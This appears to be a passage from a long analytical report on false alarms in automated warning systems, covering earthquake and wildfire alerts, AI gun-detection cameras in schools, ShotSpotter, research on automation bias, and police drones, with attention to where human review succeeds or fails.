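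The software could also check for stations that should have detected an earthquake but didn't. On 9 December 2024, a real earthquake struck the same part of Nevada, and ShakeAlert put its magnitude at 5.7 and then 5.8. According to ShakeAlert (2024), the final message used data from 31 stations, compared with five in the false alert. But the software has to wait for the waves to spread before it can count a missing detection as evidence. The first message for the December earthquake took 16 seconds and left Carson City with about 2 seconds of warning and Reno with about 6. Five more seconds of checking would have used up all of Carson City's warning and most of Reno's.

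### When the sensors are right and the software is wrong

The four-station rule does not prevent errors that arise after the sensors have correctly detected shaking. At 11:02 a.m. on 5 January 2018, a magnitude 4.4 earthquake struck off Ibaraki, north-east of Tokyo. At almost the same time, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake struck Toyama, some 350 km away. The Japan Meteorological Agency's software treated the two as one earthquake and estimated its magnitude at 6.4. The phones of millions of people in and around Tokyo sounded an alarm, as Free Malaysia Today's *Two minor quakes ‘wrongly trigger’ Japan’s alert system* (2018) reported, but no strong shaking followed.

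Both earthquakes were real, and the mistake came at the association step. It probably inflated the magnitude, because if the software attributes shaking near Toyama to an earthquake off Ibaraki, it must calculate a much larger earthquake to account for the distance. The agency issues warnings at a predicted "lower 5" on the Japanese intensity scale, but according to The Japan Times' *Earthquake warnings leave Kanto jolted* (2018), each earthquake reached only 3. Japan's instruments had also caused an earlier false alert. Trevor Mogg, writing for Digital Trends, recalls a warning of a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in August 2013 that the agency blamed on electronic noise.

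Dnews' *Ιαπωνία*, a Greek report based on The Japan Times, describes a Japanese warning in autumn 2026 of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, which would have been the strongest ever recorded. The actual earthquake was a 6.9 off Kamchatka, in Russia, and was barely felt in Japan. The agency that issued the warning said its software had misplaced the epicentre and applied a formula meant for earthquakes within Japan. The software had also used one location to calculate the magnitude and another to predict the shaking.

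The 9.9 estimate was the highest magnitude the agency's systems can transmit. A simple rule could hold back any estimate at that limit until a second method confirms it, but this would also delay the warning of a real giant earthquake. The agency withdrew the alert after eight minutes by sending its first cancellation notice for an emergency earthquake warning.

Sometimes the software only needs a little more data. On 24 August 2026, the Institute of Care-life, a laboratory in Chengdu, China, sent out an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Sichuan that turned out to be a 4.7. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the institute's estimates as the seconds passed:

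| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 3.9 |

Some deviation is inevitable in estimates made before an earthquake has ended, as the institute said, but each step of magnitude means a tenfold difference in ground motion, so the first estimate was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the false alert, but in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake it would have shortened the very brief warning for people near the epicentre. Global Times' *China earthquake authority says institute violated rules over false magnitude-7.7 alert* reports that China's official network alerted more than 10 million people at the sixth second and that the institute had no authority to issue its own alert.

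Designers could reduce the damage by having the software check how quickly its magnitude estimate is changing. A fall of 1.3 in one second is a sign that the estimate isn't yet reliable, and a cautious first alert could cover only the places closest to the epicentre. ShakeAlert's 100 km limit during the first five seconds already works roughly like this. Checking for rapid changes would have done little about the false Nevada alert, though, because the estimate stayed at 5.9.

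### A million phones are not a million independent sensors

Google's Android system detects earthquakes with phones' accelerometers, the sensors that detect when a screen rotates, which can also pick up the first signs of an earthquake (Harvard EPS, 2026). A single shaking phone may have fallen off a table, but many phones that start shaking in the same area probably indicate an earthquake. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years.

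Android's earthquake warning system is vulnerable to false alarms because other events can also shake many phones at once. Timmer (2025), in *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system*, describes three false alarms from the system's first years. Thunderstorms caused two of them, and an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third. These are common-cause failures, so more phones in the area would only have made the false signal look more convincing.

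At about 2 a.m. one Friday in February 2025, Android phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro warned of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake that never happened. 9to5Google called it the system's first widespread false alarm. Google apologised and suspended the service in Brazil. According to Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure*, the company blamed activity off the coast near São Paulo. That explanation is too vague for outsiders to judge whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

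The system's worst known failure came during the Turkish earthquakes of February 2023. It should have sent 10 million urgent "Take Action" alerts, but it sent 500,000 of its weaker "Be Aware" alerts instead (Android Authority, *Google admits Android's earthquake alerts failed ahead of deadly quake*, 2025). Be Aware alerts don't override a phone's silent mode, so they were unlikely to wake people before dawn.

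The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists among the causes unreliable phones that produced noisy data and the vibration of phones receiving the weaker alerts. The system's own warnings therefore interfered with its measurements. Seismic stations don't have this problem because they don't receive the alerts.

Google says it has fixed these faults, and there is some evidence of improvement. Google Research's *Android Earthquake Alerts* reports that the typical error in the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, studied a magnitude 6.2 earthquake at Marmara Ereğlisi, Türkiye, in 2025. The system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users, with 99% precision. But that figure describes how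 well the alerts matched the shaking in one real earthquake. It doesn't measure how often the system sends alerts when there is no earthquake. Google's own team produced most of this evidence, and The Decoder notes that the company has released no data on the 2025 Myanmar earthquake.

### Los Angeles: the right alert in the wrong place

On 9 January 2025, an evacuation alert about the Kenneth Fire reached nearly 10 million people in Los Angeles County. The fire was real, and the response was review-first, because officials decided to warn people nearby before any alert went out. According to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), they meant to reach only Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills. Deadly fires had been burning elsewhere in the county for two days, so people miles away had good reason to believe the alert.

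The mistake happened after the officials had approved the alert. Richard Danforth, head of the software supplier Genasys, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that county staff had correctly drawn the area on a map, but the shape then disappeared and the system defaulted to the whole county. A congressional report led by Representative Robert Garcia also found that officials had coded the alert properly, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

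The exact fault remains uncertain. In its reply to Garcia, Los Angeles County said that Genasys had traced the problem to version 2 of its user interface, but that nobody had been able to reproduce it. Danforth said he didn't know whether his company's software was responsible. Genasys added safeguards anyway, but it is hard to be confident that they work when nobody can reproduce the fault.

The choice of default is easier to criticise. A designer may have reasoned that warning too many people is safer than warning too few, which is often right for an earthquake alert that tells people to duck. But an unnecessary evacuation puts more people on the roads, where they can block those escaping a real fire. If the map is missing, the software could block the alert and show the operator why. This would delay the warning by a few seconds, which is usually acceptable for a wildfire.

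A correction went out about 20 minutes later, but Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* says only some residents received it. False alerts appeared again that evening and the next day, which county officials called "echoes" of the original. The Long Beach Post reports that the congressional study recommended including a timestamp and the specific evacuation area in each message. A timestamp would have let people see that a message was old, though neither change would have stopped the echoes.

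Other counties spent about a year testing the Genasys software and training staff before they switched to it, while Los Angeles County took three weeks, according to Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?* The county's decision to switch so quickly left little chance of finding the fault, though a year of tests might also have missed an error that Genasys could not reproduce.

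The mistaken evacuation of Unalaska, Alaska, began with a human error. After a magnitude 7.3 earthquake on 16 July 2025, the tsunami warning covered the coast as far as Unimak Pass, just short of the town. A city representative asked the state's emergency centre whether Unalaska was included, and someone there looked at a map and wrongly said yes. The fire chief, Ben Knowles, said the city had noticed a conflict with the national tsunami map, but the state insisted that the warning applied. The city sounded its sirens and evacuated people for a little over an hour, according to KBBI's *State emergency officials mistakenly told Unalaska to evacuate after mid-July earthquake* (2025).

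At about 1 a.m., some residents received another tsunami warning on their phones. The city cancelled it, but then another arrived. Knowles thought a phone carrier was probably to blame, but said the organisations involved were blaming one another. A misread map caused the false evacuation and a technical fault apparently caused the repeated warnings, so better staff training would address only the first problem.

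In Los Angeles County's deadliest alerting failure of January 2025, west Altadena received no evacuation alerts until after the Eaton Fire had burned through it, and all 17 of the deaths then known were in that area. Danforth said in Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* that the software had been working. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the independent review that Los Angeles County (2025) summarised in September also found serious human and organisational problems. The county's evacuation policies were outdated and contradictory and didn't make clear who was responsible for issuing warnings, and the emergency office had too few staff.

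## Human review and how it fails: camera and gunshot alerts

A reviewer can correctly dismiss a false alarm and still fail to stop the police response. On 20 October 2025, school officials in Baltimore County, Maryland, dismissed a false weapon alert within two minutes. Armed police came to Kenwood High School anyway and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating a bag of Doritos.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

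Taki Allen was waiting outside with three friends for a ride home after football practice when software monitoring the school's cameras flagged something in his hand. The software, from Omnilert, looks for objects that resemble firearms. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that the software rated its confidence at 90%, according to a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026. Omnilert's monitoring staff then looked at the image. A company spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the staff verified the image because it closely resembled a gun being held, and sent it on within seconds.

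The table follows the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), with the dispatch time added from the lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert reaches the school district |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
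| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers (alleged in the lawsuit) |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The software had given only a probability, and Omnilert's spokesman described what "appeared to be" a firearm, but the report that reached the police left out this uncertainty.

Allen told WMAR-2 News that about eight police cars pulled up and officers came towards him with guns pointed. They made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. When they showed him the image, he thought it looked like a bag of chips. The Independent's *Cops swarm and handcuff a student* quotes him on how he had held the bag: "It was two hands and one finger out." Early reports described only his arrest, while the lawsuit says officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over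 AI system* reports that police detained all four but searched one.

One officer allegedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem" (WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*). If the remark is accurate, the outcome depended partly on four frightened teenagers not running.

### An alert sent "for awareness"

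Under Baltimore County Public Schools' procedure, trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert and call the police only if they validate it. But Omnilert also sends the unreviewed alert, and later any cancellation, to principals and others, which the district says is "for awareness purposes". Principals could therefore call the police themselves before staff had reviewed the alert.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Any of them could have restarted the response after the reviewers stopped it. A principal is unlikely to treat a picture of a possible gunman at her own school as mere information.

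The principal, Kate Smith, opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The Banner reports that she told investigators she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the grounds. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer describes this as overriding the cancellation, but by Smith's account she didn't yet know about it.

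The district's spokeswoman first said that Smith had followed protocol. Within days, she clarified that administrators are expected to deal directly with the central security office. If she was unsure of the rule, a principal looking at an apparent gun could easily have been unsure too.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. He said his district had no false positives, but he also described sending principals pictures of students so that staff could talk to parents about toy weapons. He presumably counts a toy gun as a correct detection. Baltimore County's spokeswoman pointed out that her district has far more students.

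If the gun is real, withholding an unreviewed alert from a principal for two minutes leaves two minutes less to lock the doors. Omnilert could let principals lock the doors at once but route any request for police through the reviewers, as in the earlier door-lock example.

### What the Inspector General found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after complaints that the system was ineffective and targeted students of colour. It reported in November 2025 that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. He was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert had blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way he held it. These explanations overlap, and neither suggests that the error was unusual, since students often hold phones and snacks near their pockets.

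Investigators also faulted the design of the notifications, because someone zooming in on a picture on a phone can easily miss a text message cancelling the alert. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. WMAR-2 News reports that the district loses control of the alert once the police are involved. Its safety office can cancel an Omnilert notification, but it has no power to call back officers who have been sent.

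On race, the Inspector General concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't use a person's race or gender. But the software could still make more mistakes about some groups than others, because a camera may capture an object less clearly against darker skin or in poorer light. Investigators would have to compare false alerts across groups of students to find out, and news accounts of the report mention no such comparison.

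Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. That question is about her judgement, so examining the software can't answer it. Where districts install the cameras also matters. Ray and Boitey (2026) write in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* that surveillance technology is concentrated in large, urban schools with more low-income and minority students. Those students would face more false alerts even if the software treated everyone alike. Baltimore County put Omnilert in all its schools, so this inequality can't arise between schools within the district.

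The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district said that it would adopt the recommendations, that it had already retrained administrators and police that month, and that the report confirmed the district's account. More training is the weakest of these measures because the principal's mistake was missing a message, and trained people also miss messages.

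Omnilert and then-superintendent Myriam Rogers initially defended the system by saying it had worked as designed. That was true of the software and the first two reviews. In November 2026, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it was "truly sorry" for the students' fear and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The courts have not yet ruled on the lawsuit's allegations.

### How much the reviewers filter out

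According to the lawsuit, more than 99% of alerts in Baltimore County were false positives. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives the Inspector General's more specific figures. Omnilert's monitoring process filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. Some of the others showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they were not all mistakes.

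By these figures, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the district, and fewer than four needed a police response. The earlier example of an armed dispatch assumed that review catches 95% of false triggers, and Omnilert's staff seem to do about that well. But real guns are so rare that nearly everything they pass on is still something other than a gun. A second review is therefore essential before anyone sends armed officers, and the district's safety staff provided one at Kenwood.

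The students' lawyer estimates that the county has 12 false positives a day. If he is right, staff see thousands of harmless alerts for every few that matter, so the next one will probably look harmless to them too.

Reviewers also see only what the software flags, so they cannot correct a missed detection. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, which also used Omnilert. A wounded student is suing the company, alleging that the system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the shooting. The technology does sometimes find guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where a detection system identified six real firearms.

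Maryland's school safety centre is conducting a two-year study of how schools can detect deadly weapons and rapidly report them to law enforcement (MCSS (2025)). If schools report faster by shortening human review, they will send officers to more false alerts.

### When reviewers approve a false alert

A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police responded to an Omnilert alert at Parkville High School, in the same county, on a Friday evening. Staff moved students to another area while officers searched the building. They found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The district's procedure was to call police only after its safety staff had validated an alert. Either the safety staff validated a false alert, or the report to police again bypassed them.

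On 9 December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after software from ZeroEyes flagged a student carrying a clarinet. A reviewer at the company had looked at the image and forwarded the alert. The Washington Post, which examined the police report, wrote that officers expected a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon as he would a shouldered rifle. The student was dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a dress-up day. Dispatchers told police that, on closer inspection, the rifle might be a band instrument, and officers found the student hiding with others in the band room.

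ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo said that neither the company nor the school considered the alert an error, and that sending police had been better than not sending them. This defence is consistent if the reviewer's job is to pass on anything that might be a gun. But customers may believe they are paying for stricter review. In a press release three months later, ZeroEyes (2026) said its reviewers send alerts only "if these experts determine the threat is valid".

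Omnilert likewise says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. Each reviewer can reasonably forward a doubtful image if someone else will check it. The last people to check are then police officers, who may arrive with guns drawn and believe that others have already confirmed the weapon.

### Listening for gunshots

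Gunshot detectors pose the same problem with sound. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, made by the US company SoundThinking, which uses microphones on buildings and lamp posts. Software locates the noise by comparing when it reached each microphone, much as ShakeAlert locates an earthquake, and estimates whether it was gunfire. A reviewer then listens to the recording, looks at its waveform and decides whether to alert the police. The company aims to complete all of this within 60 seconds.

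For camera alerts, Omnilert advertises human verification "in as little as three seconds", followed two seconds later by a response that can include dispatching police. Reviewers of gunshot alerts get more time, but a recording of a bang contains much less information than a picture. In 2023, the Associated Press published details of a confidential ShotSpotter document that told reviewers to consider, among other things, whether the sound pattern resembled a sideways Christmas tree. The reviewer can't look down the street to rule out a firework or a backfiring car.

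Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police received 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter's reviewers had classed as probable gunshots, according to the city's Office of Inspector General in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The Inspector General also found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone, so false alerts could affect people who were nowhere near the noise.

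ShotSpotter replied that the report didn't question its accuracy, which it said an independent audit had put at 97%. The Inspector General counted alerts after which officers found evidence. That count can miss real gunfire, because people who fire a gun often leave and may take the cartridge cases with them. The 97% figure relied on police departments, which are ShotSpotter's customers, to report mistakes, so an alert counted as correct if officers found nothing and nobody complained.

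The true positive predictive value could therefore lie almost anywhere between 9% and 97%. The New York City Comptroller's audit (2024) also left most alerts unresolved. Of 940 alerts that police answered in June 2023, they confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, judged 47 (5%) unfounded, and couldn't determine the cause of the other 771 (82%). Measuring the reviewers' accuracy would require testing them on recordings whose source is known, with fireworks and gunfire mixed in realistic proportions.

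Even when a gunshot is real, officers may find nothing to do when they arrive, and answering the alert takes time from other work. Ferrazares and Topper (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, compared Chicago police districts that adopted ShotSpotter at different times. After a district adopted it, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to urgent 911 calls, and the officers arrived nearly two minutes later than before.

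A false alert can also put someone in danger. In January 2024, Chicago officers answering a ShotSpotter alert came across a boy setting off fireworks, and one of them shot at him but missed. Chicago stopped using the system that September. Some police forces now send a drone to gunshot alerts, which can show an operator the scene before officers arrive.

### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers may accept a machine's answer even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97%. When the aid recommended something that the other instruments showed to be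 wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The table shows how often each group gave the correct grade.

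| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists graded mammograms correctly less than half the time when the suggestion they were given was wrong. Grading a mammogram is harder than recognising a clarinet, so these numbers don't carry over to school cameras. But the reviewers at Omnilert and ZeroEyes also start from the software's classification, since they see an image only if the software has classified part of it as a gun. Omnilert's notifications also include an enlarged picture of the suspected weapon.

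People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg et al., 2021) reports a randomised trial, run in Copenhagen from 2018 to 2019, of software that monitored emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software analysed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random, and no alert for the rest.

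Of the suspected calls, 654 were cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%), and those who didn't recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%), a difference that could have been due to chance. Yet across all calls, the software alone detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and unaided dispatchers detected 77.5%, so the alerts could have helped.

The alerts may have failed to change dispatchers' minds because only about one in eight was real. A dispatcher who has seen that many false alerts has good reason to trust the caller's voice over the screen. But in 22 cases, the dispatcher missed a cardiac arrest that the software had flagged. Speech software has improved greatly since 2019, so the trial is now more useful as evidence about dispatchers than about machines. It shows that giving people an accurate detector doesn't guarantee that they will make better decisions.

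Automation bias and disregard for alerts need opposite remedies. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would help at a company where they forward alerts about clarinets, but it could worsen the disregard for alerts seen in Copenhagen. Managers can find out which problem they have by occasionally inserting test images, some of real guns and some of harmless objects, and recording what reviewers do with each.

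### Too little time and too little context

A reviewer needs time to find a reason to disagree with the machine. Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases a wrong suggestion led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but when it did happen, time pressure seemed to move the experts further towards the wrong suggestion.

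Twenty-eight people are too few to settle the matter, and the result is less damning than expected. It suggests that more time alone won't eliminate automation bias, though it may reduce the harm it causes.

Real guns are also rare, which makes them easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, largely because they gave up searching too soon. Weapon reviewers have an easier task in one respect, because the software marks where to look. But after dismissing hundreds of phones and umbrellas, they may dismiss a pistol as quickly, and a deadline of a few seconds leaves little chance to reconsider.

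Extra context often helps reviewers more than a longer look at the same picture. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers had up to two minutes and recognised the object as a bag of chips, according to the lawsuit, whereas Omnilert's staff had approved the image within seconds. The extra time probably helped, but the short video the district's reviewers had might have helped too. In Florida, someone who knew it was dress-up day could have explained the camouflage at once. ZeroEyes's reviewers work in a central operations centre and have no reason to know a school's calendar, while the school staff who do know it may be hiding behind locked doors by the time anyone asks them.

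### A correct decision that nobody hears

Kenwood's principal overlooked the cancellation while she was studying the picture, a mistake that experts make too. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for small lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule, and 20 of the radiologists didn't report seeing it. Eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. People who concentrate on finding one thing can miss something else in plain view. A cancellation therefore needs to replace the original alert on the screen, because a separate message leaves the picture of the supposed gun in place.

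Information from dispatchers can matter even more. *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (Taylor, 2020) tested 306 US police officers in a video simulator. Officers in one scenario met a man who suddenly pulled out a phone. Of these officers, 28% shot him when the dispatcher had said nothing about what he was holding, 62% when the dispatcher had said he appeared to be holding a gun, and 6% when the dispatcher had mentioned a phone. A simulator can't reproduce the fear or the consequences of a real encounter, but a gap that large is unlikely to disappear outside it.

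On these figures, a reviewer's correct decision could protect someone like Allen even after the police have set off, if it reaches the officers in the car. At Kenwood, ten people in the police department had received the alert. The lawsuit alleges that the cancellation went to all the original recipients, and that the responding officers had the picture of Allen with the chips but didn't look at it before they drew their guns.

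## Drones and robots sent ahead of responders

A drone that reaches a scene before officers do can correct a mistaken report in time for them to change their approach. In Dallas, a 911 caller said that an angry man in the street was waving a gun, and several patrol cars set off at speed. A police drone arrived first. Its pilot radioed that the man had a phone in his right hand and nothing in his left, and the officers turned off their lights and sirens. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* describes this as one of more than 2,000 incidents that the city's drone as first responder (DFR) programme has attended since it began on 20 May 2026.

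Drone as first responder (DFR) programs started in a pilot scheme that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran from 2017 to 2020, according to MITRE (2023). Police departments have adopted DFR largely because they are short of officers. CJTTEC reports that the average police response time in New Orleans rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023.

### One call, step by step

Products such as Prepared and RapidSOS transcribe and summarise a caller's words as they come in, then put a marker on the drone pilot's map before anyone has entered the incident in the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system. *Skydio DFR Command surpasses 10 million calls for service* (The Droning Company, 2026), a press release from the drone maker Skydio, says this can save "several minutes". In Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said Prepared saves one to two minutes.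 Part of the time saved comes from skipping a check, because a dispatcher entering the incident might notice a misheard street name.

In Dallas, the drone pilots are police officers who watch calls arrive in the computer-aided dispatch system, read the dispatchers' notes and decide which calls to attend. They send drones to nearly every road collision within range and use their experience to choose among the other calls. The programme has eight docks on fire station roofs, each covering a two-mile radius. The table compares the Dallas routine with the automated versions that companies advertise.

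| Step | Who does it in Dallas | Automated version on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the call | Dispatchers, who add notes | AI transcribes the call and marks the location (Prepared, RapidSOS) |
| Choosing the calls and the drone | A police pilot | Software judges whether the call warrants a drone and launches the nearest one (Aerodome) |
| Flying to the scene | A police pilot, remotely | Software plans the route around terrain and buildings (Skydio) |
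| Watching the scene | The pilot, who radios what he or she sees | Software follows a person or vehicle that the operator selects (Skydio) |
| Deciding what to do | Patrol officers | Still left to people |

Drone pilots don't formally decide how police respond, but their reports can largely settle it. Sergeant Yancy Graves, who runs the Dallas programme, says that pilots "don't make decisions. They give information." That understates their influence, since a pilot who reports a phone instead of a gun has largely determined how the officers will approach. In one case, a man told 911 he was about to jump from a parking garage, and a pilot found him with a thermal camera. Police sent two cars instead of the 15 that Graves said a search of the building would have needed.

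The second row of the table is the most consequential because an AI system, rather than a dispatcher, decides which calls warrant a drone. CJTTEC says Aerodome's software can do this but does not name a police force that uses it this way. Flock Safety, which now owns Aerodome, also sells a more cautious system. Firehouse's *Flock 911 Aerodome Prompts Drone Launches During 9-1-1 Calls* describes a pilot reading a live transcript and clicking to send the drone to the caller's GPS coordinates.

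### Automatic flight is common, automatic launch is not

Companies and police forces use "autonomous" for both automatic flight, where a person decides to send the drone and software flies it, and automatic launch, where the drone takes off without anyone's approval. This makes automatic launch seem more common than it is. CJTTEC says that the manufacturer BRINC "enables autonomous deployment", but a staff member first has to type an address or drop a pin on a map. Police in Redmond, Washington, operate their drones mainly autonomously, but flight staff manage each one.

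Several companies offer automatic launch. SoundThinking (2025), the maker of the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, says that a drone "automatically launches" when an alert arrives and often reaches the scene within one to three minutes. Skydio advertises the same connection for its drones. Jones (2026), writing for Motorola Solutions, says that police can set drones to launch as soon as a high-priority 911 call enters the computer-aided dispatch system.

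These products differ in how much a person checks before launch. In SoundThinking's *Drone as First Responder for Campus*, the drone launches "without manual intervention", but only after a reviewer has listened to the recording and confirmed gunfire. A system from EAGL and DefendEye has no such step. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Autonomous Drone System Integrates Wireless Gunshot Detection for Rapid Response* (2025) describes the process as fully autonomous. Software validates the sound and a drone launches in under 10 seconds, which leaves no time for a person to listen to the recording and think about it.

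Police in Pueblo, Colorado, use ShotSpotter gunshot detection and BRINC drones but don't launch a drone without approval. According to SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration*, they first consider the wind, other missions in the area and whether the alert is within range. Someone who has only heard the audio can't check these things, but software probably could, since some docks already have weather sensors and the system tracks its drones' locations. Pueblo's reasons therefore justify a check before launch, but they don't show that a person has to do it.

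Sources disagree about how often drones launch without human approval. DroneXL's *Drone as First Responder (DFR)* (2026) describes automatic dispatch as normal for these programmes, whereas CJTTEC, which drew on interviews with police departments, says that in most programmes people monitor the calls and decide whether to launch. Dallas fits CJTTEC's account. The clearest example of automatic launch is in Montevideo, where Uruguay's interior ministry has linked drones directly to a citywide gunshot detection system. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the ministry wants the system to be a model for Latin America, but gives no results.

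Nobody has a reliable count of drone as first responder (DFR) programmes or of automatic launches. CJTTEC puts the number of US programmes at several dozen, while DroneXL (2026) refers to more than 1,100 agencies. The larger figure matches the number of public safety organisations with FAA permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight, and many of those may not run a DFR programme. Launches that no person approves are therefore probably rare in the United States, but nobody knows what percentage of launches they make up.

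Police usually have time for someone to approve each launch. In Dallas, for example, pilots average 27 flights a day over a ten-hour shift, or about one every 22 minutes.

### What the response times show

Brookhaven, Georgia, has some of the best published figures. Its drones answered more than 1,700 calls in 2024 and arrived before officers on 72% of them. Their response time averaged 70 seconds that year and may have improved, since Captain Abrem Ayana says in Skydio's press release that it is now under 60 seconds. In Orlando's trial, a single drone arrived before officers on 33% of calls. Asheville, North Carolina, says its drones can reach 62% of calls in its downtown zone within two minutes.

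These numbers depend heavily on which calls a programme counts. Brookhaven's two launch sites cover only about half of the city, so residents elsewhere do not benefit from the 70-second average. Staff also choose calls where a drone would be useful. The figures come from police departments or their suppliers, who have reason to publish good ones.

Police in Chula Vista, California, estimate that video from about 1,000 drone flights showed that no patrol car was needed, which freed officers for other calls. This benefit doesn't depend on launching a few seconds sooner. Arrival times don't show whether drones make encounters safer. To find that out, a department would need to compare injuries and use of force on similar calls with and without a drone. CJTTEC recommends that departments track such outcomes.

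The case for speed is strongest when the drone carries something the patient needs. In 2023, Sofia Schierbeck and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health on Swedish drones that carried defibrillators to suspected cardiac arrests. The drone arrived before the ambulance in 37 of the 55 cases where arrival times could be compared, with a median lead of 3 minutes and 14 seconds.

Only 18 of those 37 patients turned out to have had a cardiac arrest. Bystanders attached the defibrillator to six of them, it shocked two, and one was alive 30 days later. The study is too small to show how many lives such drones would save, but it does show that a three-minute lead helps only if someone at the scene is willing and able to use the device. The false triggers seem to have done little harm, because an unneeded defibrillator can be returned to its base.

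### One pilot for four drones

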